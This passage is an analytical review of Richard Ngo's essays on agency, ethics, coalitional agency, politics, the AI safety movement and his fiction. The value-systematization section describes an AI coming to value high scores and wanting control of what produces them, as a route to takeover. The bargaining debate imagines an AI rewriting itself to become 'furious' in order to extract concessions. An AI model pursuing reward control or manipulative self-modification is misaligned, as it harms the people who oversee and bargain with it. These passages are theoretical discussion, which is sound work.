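John Wentworth, an alignment researcher, replied that Bayesians can already handle vagueness by treating a speaker's meaning as an unknown and assigning probabilities to the possible meanings. Ngo answered with the example of a friend who predicts that humanity will be extinct in 100 years. If the friend never considered whether that includes people who have uploaded their minds, or whose descendants have become another species through genetic engineering, there is no hidden meaning to find. Wentworth said that the uncertainty could then remain, even for someone who knew every physical fact. Another commenter doubted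 the move from propositions to models, because a model written as equations is itself a set of propositions.

These replies are stronger against fuzzy truth than against the complaint about new theories. Ngo has since said it was a mistake to open the essay with fuzzy truth, and that the 2018 and 2020 essays "weren't great".

The fullest defence of AIXI came from a researcher who had heard Ngo dismiss it at a conference. The researcher argued that AIXI describes what success is, and that an agent's internal workings are useful only if they help it form accurate beliefs and reach its goals. A neat design can also work in practice, as shown by a cut-down version of AIXI, which keeps its beliefs separate from its reward and learned a wide variety of games from scratch.

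Ngo replied that realistic agents will resemble AIXI only once they are well past superintelligence. The chess program Stockfish can ignore every rule of thumb because it has calculated so many lines of play. Nobody can calculate the real world like that, so a mind needs some part that can object to a clever plan because such plans usually fail, even if it can't find the flaw. The critic later doubted that Bayesianism is a complete theory of intelligence but did not adopt Ngo's alternative.

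### Ethics without a perfect theory

Ngo had already applied the same distrust to morality. *Arguments for moral indefinability* (2019) claims that no ethical theory can be simple, precise and non-arbitrary while giving acceptable answers to every dilemma. For example, most people think that killing children is terrible and that choosing not to have them is fine. They also think extinction would be terrible whether everyone died or everyone stopped having children. Each judgement makes sense at its own scale, but it is hard to derive them all from one principle.

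Some philosophers would let an idealised version of oneself decide such cases after long reflection. Ngo objects that there is no single correct way to idealise a person, and that the idealised self might find Ngo's arguments convincing. Maximising makes matters worse, because a true maximiser of happiness would kill anyone less than perfectly happy if a perfectly happy replacement were available. Ngo writes that reasoning about such a person feels remarkably like reasoning about an unsafe AGI. Ngo still thinks utilitarianism points in the right direction, towards "lots of good things", and that people can move that way without going as far as possible.

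One LessWrong commenter on *Arguments for moral indefinability* would sooner give up the idea that there is one ethics than tolerate indefinability. Another agreed that reflection could reach many different conclusions, but thought that most people would be content with any of them and that a very powerful agent will have to settle the hard cases somehow. The claim about most people is a guess, but the point about powerful agents is hard to avoid.

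Agents may also simplify their values without anyone asking them to. Ngo calls this *value systematization*, in which an agent comes to treat its earlier values as special cases of simpler, broader ones. For example, someone who values honesty, keeping promises and helping friends might decide that all three matter because they make people happier. The new value extends to strangers and future generations, but it also justifies lying whenever a lie would make people happier.

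An AI system that has learned to value good marks for its code, essays and answers might come to see these as examples of one value, getting high scores. It would then have a reason to want control of anything that produces scores. Ngo considers this process, value systematization, the most plausible way for AGIs to acquire broad misaligned goals that would motivate a takeover.

Agents may not have to do this. People with conflicting values often follow whichever feels stronger at the time. One commenter suspected that in many self-described strict utilitarians, a confused verbal part of the mind is fighting the other parts. Ngo next set out to describe a similar kind of mind.

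### Coalitional agency

In March 2025 Ngo sketched a theory that draws on two others, and described what each lacks. One of them, expected utility theory, separates beliefs from goals, although an agent frames both in the same concepts and learning a new concept can change both. It also doesn't account well for habits an agent learns by trial and error before it knows why they work.

Active inference is a theory from neuroscience in which the brain constantly predicts its own inputs. Higher levels of the brain, which represent things like dogs and faces, predict the activity of lower levels, which represent lines and shapes. When a prediction and an observation conflict, the brain can revise the prediction or act to make it come true. A goal is a prediction too rigid to revise, so someone who firmly predicts being warm but feels cold puts on a coat. Expected utility maximisation is a special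 case if each outcome's utility is taken to be the logarithm of its predicted probability. Ngo's criticism is that active inference has no account of how goals compete or bargain, even though the biggest obstacle to a goal is often another goal in the same mind.

Ngo's proposed replacement, coalitional agency, treats an agent as a group of subagents that compete and cooperate, each made of smaller subagents. Marvin Minsky had the basic idea in *The Society of Mind* (1986). Ngo stops dividing at subagents with tasks such as picking up a cup within the next second, which might as well be tiny utility maximisers. The theory is meant to be scale-free, applying to parts of a mind, people, companies and countries. If it is, Ngo argues, evidence from economics, sociology and politics can improve technical work on alignment.

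One route to the theory is to work out what utility maximisers would form if they merged. The economist John Harsanyi proved that, under reasonable-looking assumptions, the result is a maximiser whose utility is a weighted sum of theirs. Suppose Alice and Bob have ten cakes to share, and each values every cake equally. If Alice gets x cakes and the weights are 0.6 for her and 0.4 for Bob, the sum is 0.6x + 0.4(10 − x), which is 4 + 0.2x. An even split scores 5 and giving Alice everything scores 6, so Alice gets everything. With equal weights, every division scores 5, so the merged agent is indifferent between them and a tiny bribe could move all ten cakes from one person to the other.

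Alice and Bob could toss a coin, but a utility maximiser can't prefer the toss to both possible results. Preferring the toss because it is fair violates the independence axiom, which the mathematician Scott Garrabrant has argued for dropping on similar grounds. The loser also has a strong reason to back out.

Ngo prefers "I cut, you choose". Alice makes two piles and Bob picks one. If she made piles of seven and three, he would take the seven, so she makes two piles of five. Neither has to trust the other or find out how much the other likes cake. Ngo calls such a procedure incentive-compatible, meaning that each participant does best by following the rules honestly.

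That isn't strictly true once the cakes differ. Say five are chocolate and five vanilla, Alice likes both, and she knows Bob only eats chocolate. She can offer him a choice between three chocolate cakes and a pile of two chocolate and five vanilla. Bob takes the three and she keeps the other seven. Both get more than half by their own standards, but Alice does best by exploiting what she knows about Bob's tastes.

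Subagents can't foresee every decision, so Ngo would have them bargain over procedures instead of outcomes. They might vote, divide decisions by type, or take turns at random. The drawback is that a coalition with rules like these may have nothing recognisable as beliefs or goals.

The other route is to start with an active inference agent and find a way to keep its subagents honest. For beliefs, Ngo proposes a prediction market, where subagents trade shares that pay a dollar if a claim is true. A subagent that thinks a claim is 70% likely will buy a share at 50 cents, which pushes the price up. Subagents that predict well grow richer and gain influence. Garrabrant had already helped design such a market for predicting mathematical proofs, and Ngo came to see it as a step towards a formal account of science, with traders in the role of theories.

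Actions need a different mechanism, because carrying out a plan requires control of all its parts. Ngo suggests an auction for the right to act, in which the winner collects the resulting reward. A subagent that expects a reward of 8 has no reason to bid 9, although a commenter pointed out that overbidding might benefit the subagent in the long run if it misled the other subagents.

For disputes about values, which no later observation can settle, Ngo turns to voting by random ballot. The agent chooses each option with a probability equal to its share of the votes. Suppose two subagents have half the votes each, and each values its own favourite at 10 and the other's at 0. Voting for their favourites is worth 5 to each on average. If a third option is worth 7 to both, both do better if they both vote for it instead. Ngo admits that this also gives subagents a reason to start from extreme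 positions to win concessions.

Ngo hypothesises that the two routes lead to the same place, and that utility maximisers bargaining over how to make decisions would, in many cases, settle on something like these markets, auctions and votes. The coalition would then have beliefs after all, in the form of market prices, and goals, in the form of vote results. The researcher Andrew Critch has shown that maximisers with different beliefs should bet their future influence on who is right. This supports the part of the hypothesis about markets, but there is no similar result for auctions and votes.

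### Would a coalition hold together?

A critic on the Alignment Forum thought the cake example was unfair to utility maximisers, because Alice and Bob could make their deal before they know what the cakes will cost. Suppose a fixed budget buys 12 cakes for the person who turns out cheaper to supply or 8 for the other, and each is equally likely to be the cheaper one. Splitting the budget gives each person 6 or 4 cakes, an average of 5. Spending it all on the person who is cheaper to supply gives each 12 or none, an average of 6, so both should agree to equal weights. And if each extra cake is worth less than the last, maximising the weighted sum no longer gives extreme results. When utility is the square root of the number of cakes, weights of 0.6 and 0.4 give Alice about seven cakes and Bob about three.

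Ngo accepted all this but said it fails when the bargaining is even slightly less than ideal. Both sides have reasons to lie about costs, and whoever learns that they will get nothing has a reason to break the deal. An ally of Alice's could also interfere by selling pies cheaply on condition that Alice eats them. These problems make the cake example an argument about trust, which is better than the original argument about division.

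A second critic argued that two AI systems would want a merger that wastes nothing, and that any such merger maximises a weighted sum of their utilities. Ngo compared this to a marriage in which one partner makes every decision and promises to consider the other's wishes. This might be efficient, but few people would accept it, because nothing holds that partner to the promise. Another participant suggested that the two systems could jointly build a successor and check its code. Ngo thought this would work only if the successor's goals were written explicitly in the code, which they are not in a neural network. Even then, a system could first rewrite itself to become furious if it got no cake, and use that to bargain for more.

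The Portuguese man o' war is a colony of specialised organisms that cooperate so closely that people mistake it for a single jellyfish. The defender of AIXI, however, expected coalitions to collapse, because subagents could pick a leader at random and obey it from then on. Ngo replied that choosing a random leader is very inefficient, and that countries that fall into dictatorship tend to be overtaken by those that don't. Whether a random leader is inefficient depends on the case. With ten identical cakes, a random leader gives Alice and Bob five each on average, the same as an even split. The point about dictatorship is a claim about countries, and Ngo would need the scale-free theory to apply it to minds.

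Selection gives a reason to doubt that it carries over. A person's organs survive or die together, so evolution favours close cooperation between them, while two neighbours can fare very differently. Small groups can also rely on their members knowing each other, which a company of thousands can't. The same problem may arise for AI, because developers usually train a model as a single unit. A scale-free theory could treat the strength of shared selection as a variable, but then much of what people want to predict would depend on that variable.

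Jan Kulveit is pursuing a very similar programme. In *Hierarchical Agency* (2024), a conversation with the chatbot Claude, Kulveit calls for a mathematical theory of agents composed of agents, comparable to game theory for conflict and cooperation. The theory must treat a group and its members as the same type of object. A theory in which agents vote and the result is a contract doesn't meet this requirement, because a contract isn't an agent. Ngo's attempt to find beliefs and goals in a coalition would meet it, if it works. Kulveit also wants to describe how a whole can grow stronger at the expense of its parts or be kind to them, and hopes such a theory would help explain value systematization.

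A reviewer of Kulveit's essay supplied a toy model in which an agent has intent if some combination of beliefs and values makes its decision the single best one. Two players each choose heads, tails or a coin toss. If both toss coins, each may be acting intentionally, perhaps because each expects the other to exploit any fixed choice. But the pair has no collective intent, since no set of values makes a completely random result the single best one. If each chooses a definite side, the pair does have collective intent. The model gives a precise sense in which two agents can fail to form a single agent, but it leaves out bargaining.

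Researchers whom Ngo mentors at MATS, a training programme for alignment research, are doing further formal work. One project extends results on Löbian cooperation, in which two programs read each other's code and each cooperates if it can prove that the other will. A theorem by the logician Martin Löb allows both proofs to succeed. The project replaces proof with probability, which would suit neural networks better, since people can prove very little about them. A second project applies evolutionary models of selection at several levels to the circuits inside neural networks, which bears on the doubt about scale. A third treats a person's past, present and future selves as players whose interests partly conflict. In 2025 Ngo expected significant progress on coalitional agency during 2026. Proving that the two routes meet would first require stating the hypothesis exactly, which Ngo did not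 attempt in the 2025 essay.

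## What do the political essays and the fiction say about power, the AI safety movement and good futures?

If coalitional agency applies at every scale, a country is also an agent made of subagents, and people know far more about how countries hold together than about how minds do. In *Power Lies Trembling* (2025), Ngo begins with cases where countries fail to hold together, drawing mainly on *Seizing Power*, a study of military coups by the political scientist Naunihal Singh. Singh spent hundreds of hours interviewing people on both sides of the coups in Ghana, where there were ten attempts between 1966 and 1983.

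Singh argues that a coup is a coordination game. One standard theory treats it instead as an election, which the plotters win if enough people dislike the government, and another treats it as a battle for key targets. In Singh's account, officers want above all to be on the winning side, partly to survive and partly to avoid bloodshed, so each tries to guess what the others will do. A hated dictator can stay in power for years because everyone expects everyone else to obey. This is also why plotters seize radio stations and announce that they have already won. An officer who doesn't believe the broadcast may still go along with it if he thinks other officers will believe it.

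Jerry Rawlings, a low-ranking Ghanaian soldier, took power with fewer than a dozen armed troops, after the government had made itself look weak by broadcasting warnings about him. In 1991 the Soviet plotters had overwhelming force around the Russian parliament, but they bickered while Boris Yeltsin made speeches from inside it, and the coup failed. Ngo points out that capturing Yeltsin at the start could have changed the result, so the battle theory is partly right too. Singh also makes few predictions in advance. Ngo offers one, that radio will stay important in coups in developing countries even where most people get their news elsewhere, because it has so few channels that everyone knows what everyone else has heard.

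### Why stable regimes fall suddenly

The economist Timur Kuran finds the same process in ordinary politics. Preference falsification means publicly stating a preference that differs from your private one because of social pressure. Kuran cites a study from the 1970s in which 18% of white Americans favoured segregation but 47% believed that most white Americans did. That kind of mistake can keep an unpopular policy in place, and the policy can then collapse quickly once people find out what others think. More contentiously, Kuran wrote in 1995 that white Americans had immediately begun to falsify another preference, hiding their opposition to affirmative action for fear of being called racist.

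A small example shows how sudden the change can be. Suppose ten people would each join a protest once enough others had. The first needs nobody else, the second needs one other person, the third needs two, and so on up to the tenth, who needs nine. The first person starts protesting, the second joins, and soon all ten are protesting. If the second person instead needs two others, the first protests alone, because everyone else is waiting for at least two people. A pollster would struggle to tell the two groups apart, since their opinions are almost identical.

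For larger populations, Ngo uses a curve showing how many people would do something, given how many already do. If 35% of people wear masks and seeing this would lead 50% to wear them, mask-wearing will grow until the two numbers match. That level is stable if the curve is shallow enough there that each person who switches leads fewer than one other to switch. If the curve is steeper, a small change keeps growing. Ngo thinks the curve for a coup is so steep that the only stable outcomes have everyone on the same side.

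The model is crude, as Ngo acknowledges. It sorts people into supporters and opponents, although most are uncommitted, and it cannot represent momentum. It also treats everyone alike, when people mostly respond to those around them.

Ngo advises speaking more openly, because many people may silently agree. A speaker who convinces nobody still adds one to the visible number of supporters. In the stalled protest above, one newcomer willing to march regardless would bring the total to two. That would be enough for the two people who will march only if two others do, and everyone else would then follow.

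The essay's last step is more doubtful. Ngo argues that people's decisions depend so much on each other that nobody can predict the crowd first and then choose, so someone deciding whether to march has to act on something like the faith that the philosopher Søren Kierkegaard admired in Abraham, and hope that others are doing the same. Ngo's examples include Gandhi and Alexei Navalny. But Navalny returned to Russia and died in prison with the government still in place, and nobody in a crowd can tell whether one more person will tip it. Six months later Ngo added a postscript that expressed hesitation about the focus on popular revolt, since a successful uprising doesn't ensure a better government.

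### Power without a leader

*Elite coordination via the consensus of power* extends Ngo's argument from coups, which have two sides and end quickly, to elites who must take positions on hundreds of issues over many years. The "consensus of power" is the set of norms that are common knowledge in a ruling elite, with more weight given to more powerful people. Something is common knowledge if everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on. People will enforce a norm they privately dislike because they expect punishment if they don't. On this account, legitimacy is a self-sustaining expectation, because power consists largely of other people's willingness to defer.

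Ngo's main example is "wokeness", a label for the progressive politics of race and gender that spread through American institutions in the 2010s. It had no obvious leader, yet newspapers, universities and companies changed their positions together. Ngo rejects a grand conspiracy as an explanation, and thinks theories of contagious ideas explain how beliefs spread but not how believers coordinate.

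A conspiracy and a consensus should also behave differently. A conspiracy can carry out a complicated plan but may be destroyed if its leaders are exposed, while a consensus is hard to attack and slow to correct itself because nobody runs it. Ngo argues that any conspiracy strong enough to remove Joe Biden from the 2024 presidential race would have chosen a more electable replacement than Kamala Harris, whereas a consensus could only settle on the most prominent name. This is a good kind of test, but not decisive, because Harris also had practical advantages, including access to the existing campaign's money.

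Ngo writes that for most of history, the consensus depended on who could deploy soldiers. Liberalism restrained that kind of consensus and left one that depends on who can spread ideas, which is much less bloody but can drift further from reality. Ngo wants a "liberalism 2.0" to restrain this second kind, but he hasn't yet said what it would contain.

One commenter objected that the humanities have long studied ruling-class culture and that elite universities have always produced people who think alike. Ngo accepted that he was reinventing existing ideas but wanted concepts that connect to game theory. Another commenter objected to his use of the Soviet word "apparatchiks" for people who uphold the consensus, because a Soviet official's power came from the party, while Western activists associate freely. This difference matters for the remedy, because restraining activists looks much less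 liberal if they win by persuading people.

### Healthy coalitions and frightened ones

*Well-foundedness as an organizing principle of healthy minds* defines an agent as coherent if its parts can act together despite their disagreements, and well-founded if conflicts between the parts don't cause conflicts inside them. In Ngo's account, a coalition held together by fear of punishment can look very orderly but lacks well-foundedness.

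Ngo imagines two divided countries. In Holistan, the east opposes the west. The two sides may go to war, but they can also sign a treaty or separate, and neighbours will still trust one another afterwards. In Fractistan, the hostile groups live on the same streets, so every town has its own version of the conflict, and a peace deal leaves people surrounded by former enemies. Ngo compares this to Rwanda and Bosnia. North Korea is the reverse of Holistan. It is very coherent but has weak foundations, because repression has pushed dissent down into families and private thoughts.

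As evidence for the value of being well-founded, Ngo cites western Europe's rapid recovery after the Second World War, describing the war as mostly a conflict between nations. This offers some support, but Italy fought a civil war during that conflict and recovered quickly too.

Ngo argues that repressing the parts, rather than letting them express themselves, makes the average outcome worse but less variable. That suits a country facing invasion or a person who would ruin their career with an outburst. Letting the parts speak can turn out very well or badly. For example, a couple who stop sniping about housework and discuss the fears behind it may grow closer or separate. Ngo thinks people repress too much because their instincts come from a poorer and more dangerous world.

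One objection is that spreading a conflict downwards is sometimes right. For example, a body should fight a virus wherever it finds one, and a company's staff should take sides if a manager is embezzling. Ngo has not yet defined well-foundedness precisely, and would need a definition that separates these cases from the harmful ones.

Fear also distorts how coalitions see each other. In *Underdog bias rules everything around me*, also from 2025, Ngo argues that people underrate their own side's power and overrate their enemies'. They know their own side's quarrels and shortages in detail, but only see the other side from a distance. For example, regulators see themselves as underpaid officials up against companies with enormous lobbying budgets, while the companies see themselves as facing officials who can block a merger and competitors who are trying to ruin them.

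The best evidence comes from experiments on the "hostile media effect", in which pro-Israel and pro-Palestinian students watched the same news clip and each group tended to think it would turn viewers against their own side. The experiments show a bias about fairness, which Ngo extends to power with examples. Ngo openly speculates that the bias arose because our ancestors couldn't easily change tribes, so fighting harder was the only sensible response to being weak.

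Ngo suggests telling yourself that the other side is as scared of you as you are of them. A commenter replied that two sides can be equally scared when only one of them is right to be. Ngo's essay allows for this, since he never says the fear is baseless, but the slogan doesn't help you judge which side is actually stronger.

### The politics curriculum

In October 2025 Ngo and the writer Samo Burja released a curriculum called "21st Century Civilization", with readings for eleven weekly discussions. Its introduction says Western countries used to build infrastructure quickly, keep urban crime low and run competent bureaucracies, but can't today. It describes modern elites as often unserious and says there seem to be no adults in the room, a phrase Ngo had used in 2022. One week covers AI, and the last is about cultivating virtue. Ngo says the topics include racial differences in IQ, anti-white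 racism and the feminisation of academia, and that the curriculum also has rationalist essays and "hippie-inspired" material on emotions.

One critic called the opening claim about decline objectively false. Spain has doubled its high-speed rail since 2010, to nearly 4,000 kilometres, and several large American cities recently recorded their lowest murder rates since the 1950s and 1960s. These examples refute a general claim of decline in the West, though particular places may still be declining.

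A second critic thought the curriculum focused on the wrong dangers. In the critic's view, ordinary people have more to fear from losing their jobs, homes or healthcare, and the common cause is exploitation by elites. Ngo answered that healthy labour and housing markets would make those losses much less frightening, and that overregulation keeps those markets unhealthy. He added that the curriculum does cover exploitation, but that much exploitation destroys wealth instead of transferring it, as in American healthcare. The critic pointed out that novels set in England in the early 1800s, Turkey in the 1920s and India in the 1980s are full of the same fears, and that overregulation can't explain them all. I find the critic more convincing, because even an efficient market can leave one side with little bargaining power.

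Ngo's economic evidence had been challenged before. In a talk to effective altruists, *Third-wave AI safety needs sociopolitical thinking*, Ngo showed a graph of the US economy growing by 55% between 2000 and 2022 and the EU's by 35%. A listener noted that the US population had grown by about 20% and the EU's by about 5%, which makes growth per person about 29% in both. Others then found sources showing that American productivity has grown much faster since 1995, and the argument ended in a technical dispute about how to value past output.

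In 2026 an alignment organisation called Resolution offered Ngo a research post and then withdrew the offer, partly because of the curriculum. By Ngo's account, its leaders feared that hiring someone with his public views so early would put off other researchers, and one of them, Geoffrey Irving, was more concerned about Ngo's tweets than the curriculum. Ngo had no sense that any particular researcher had objected. If none had, Resolution was acting on what it expected others to think, as people do in a consensus of power.

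Some commenters thought Resolution was right to worry, because Ngo had retweeted an anti-immigration account and they considered several of its other posts racist. Ngo replied that it was a single retweet, and that much of what the account posted seemed exaggerated and distasteful but contained some truth. Ngo declined to call the posts "reprehensible", and later admitted to having been defensive. Other commenters disliked Ngo's politics but agreed that an organisation hoping for original ideas should be able to tolerate uncomfortable ones.

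### How a movement defeats itself

Ngo's harshest political analysis is of the AI safety movement. It relies on the idea of pessimization, bringing about the opposite of your goal. An enemy may cause this deliberately, or you may cause it by accident when you give other people ideas or tools. For example, a system for deflecting asteroids could also steer one towards Earth, and since dangerous asteroids are so rare, misuse might be the larger risk. A movement may also sabotage itself because its members would lose status if the problem went away.

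*Pessimization is just ordinary failure*, a reply on LessWrong, rejects the concept. It argues that activists often lose, make serious mistakes or attract opportunists because they take on hard problems against strong opposition. The critic thinks Ngo is comparing real movements with imaginary ones that never go wrong, and that it would be fairer to compare them with whoever would have taken their place. In the critic's view, AI safety advocates would probably have been replaced by optimistic futurists who didn't notice the danger at all. Ngo answered that the concept is meant to show which virtues would prevent such mistakes, and that failing to specify the mechanisms would count against it.

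Ngo makes the detailed case in his 2026 series *What just happened?*. The movement's stated plan was to advance alignment faster than capabilities (what AI systems can do). He argues that its members instead became some of the most effective people in the world at advancing capabilities, and that the distinction between alignment and capabilities research has lost most of its meaning.

The second post, *What just happened?*, traces this through OpenAI. Alignment researchers developed reinforcement learning from human feedback, and people preferred answers from a model trained this way to answers from a model more than a hundred times larger that wasn't. Another project, WebGPT, taught a model to browse the internet. Its supporters told Ngo that looking things up would make models more honest, and several safety-minded researchers joined. Its code and methods then contributed to ChatGPT, whose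 launch brought many billions of dollars into AI. Paul Christiano, who worked on the feedback method, has argued that ChatGPT would have had much the same effect without it.

Ngo also criticizes a common argument for speeding up AI progress. An "overhang" is an unused resource, such as spare computing power, that could allow a sudden and dangerous jump once somebody uses it. People argued that using it up early would make later progress slower and safer. That works only if something else is scarce later. But Ngo found safety advocates using the argument to defend faster algorithms, more investment and greater public awareness all at once, which leaves very little to slow progress down.

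Ngo thinks the movement failed to stop this because its members were afraid to criticise powerful people and too charitable about their motives. Ngo once downvoted a post about the lack of criticism of AI companies, for fear it would alienate OpenAI, and on discovering this later was horrified by "how sycophantic my past self was".

Ngo argues that people who tend to produce the opposite of their stated goals can't be trusted with great power. He doesn't claim to know that faster progress has been bad for the world, but his argument still requires some idea of what would have happened otherwise. One commenter suggested that capabilities were much easier to advance than alignment, and that drawing attention to AGI was always going to make some people race towards it. If so, the movement may have had no better option, and its record is weaker evidence about its members' judgement. This is the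 strongest reply to the series, though it doesn't excuse the silence about OpenAI.

Other replies questioned Ngo's alternative. Wei Dai, an early contributor to the field, said that Yudkowsky's institute had planned to build a self-improving AI with a small team, so the early movement was not a good example of clear thinking. Ngo responded that this plan at least failed gracefully, because it began with theory. Another critic agreed that much current safety work is terrible but thought intelligence was too complicated for an elegant theory. Ngo asked whether people would have said the same about motion before Newton or life before Darwin. In 2018, Ngo himself had compared intelligence to biological fitness and warned against expecting neat equations.

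### Anthropic, effective altruism and virtue

Ngo's list of the movement's continuing mistakes, quoted in *Did the alignment community underestimate its power?*, includes trusting Anthropic too much, as it once trusted OpenAI. This charge is important because of Anthropic's weight in the field. *Have we already lost?*, by another writer, estimates that Anthropic employed more of the field's talent than any other organisation in 2024, and more than all the others combined by 2026. Ngo thinks the rest of effective altruism may end up mainly as a recruiting pipeline for Anthropic. A commenter on the retrospective warned that many of the people Ngo hopes to convince think it is good that Anthropic exists. They argued that whichever company took its place would have done less good alignment research, and that the world now has a leading developer that worries about AI takeover and would probably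 support a pause.

Ngo has disengaged from effective altruism partly over its ties to one company but, more fundamentally, is now sceptical of both the movement's AI safety work and its original spirit. Advocates sometimes calculate that AI safety does far more good per dollar than giving cash to poor people. Ngo replies that a communist could use similar reasoning to show the same for a proletarian revolution. In both cases, the person's worldview determines the answer before they do the calculation.

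In his talk on third-wave AI safety, Ngo had also complained that people close to government worry about AI causing anarchy but worry too little about the state using it to gain power. A commenter answered that the American left already distrusts large technology companies and the security agencies that work with them. Ngo agreed that this could make a difference.

Ngo recommends virtues such as honesty, courage and integrity in place of calculation. People rightly trust their disgust at rotten food without knowing why evolution gave it to them, and Ngo thinks they can trust their cooperative instincts in a similar way. The analogy is weaker for AGI, because those instincts developed among people who had never faced anything like it. Another problem is that people can choose whichever virtues suit them. One reader of the retrospective argued in response that a community's rules are hard to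 change once settled, whereas someone who judges by consequences can always find new evidence for taking the powerful job.

Ngo has felt this temptation himself. After Resolution withdrew its offer, he decided he had accepted it too quickly. The organisation plans to automate alignment research, and a system that can do that could probably automate capabilities research too. Ngo wrote down this worry during the interviews but did not press Resolution on it.

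### Imagined futures

Ngo's interest in how people treat one another predates the political essays. *Characterising utopia* (2020) argues that a good future depends on people's relationships as well as their individual traits. Even if technology gave everyone a long life, perfect health and a brilliant mind, they could still be lonely or cruel to each other.

In the fiction, such relationships come under strain. The title story of *The Gentle Romance*, a collection of 22 stories published in December 2025, begins with a man who wears augmented-reality glasses but leaves their AI assistant switched off because he hates the thought of it judging him. He and the assistant grow closer as the story moves into the distant future. In *The King and the Golem*, a king who has everything except trust asks his subjects to bring him the most trustworthy thing in the kingdom, and one candidate is a golem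 that obeys its maker. *The Ants and the Grasshopper* retells Aesop's fable several times, with the grasshopper arriving hungry in winter and the ants having to decide what they owe someone who didn't prepare.
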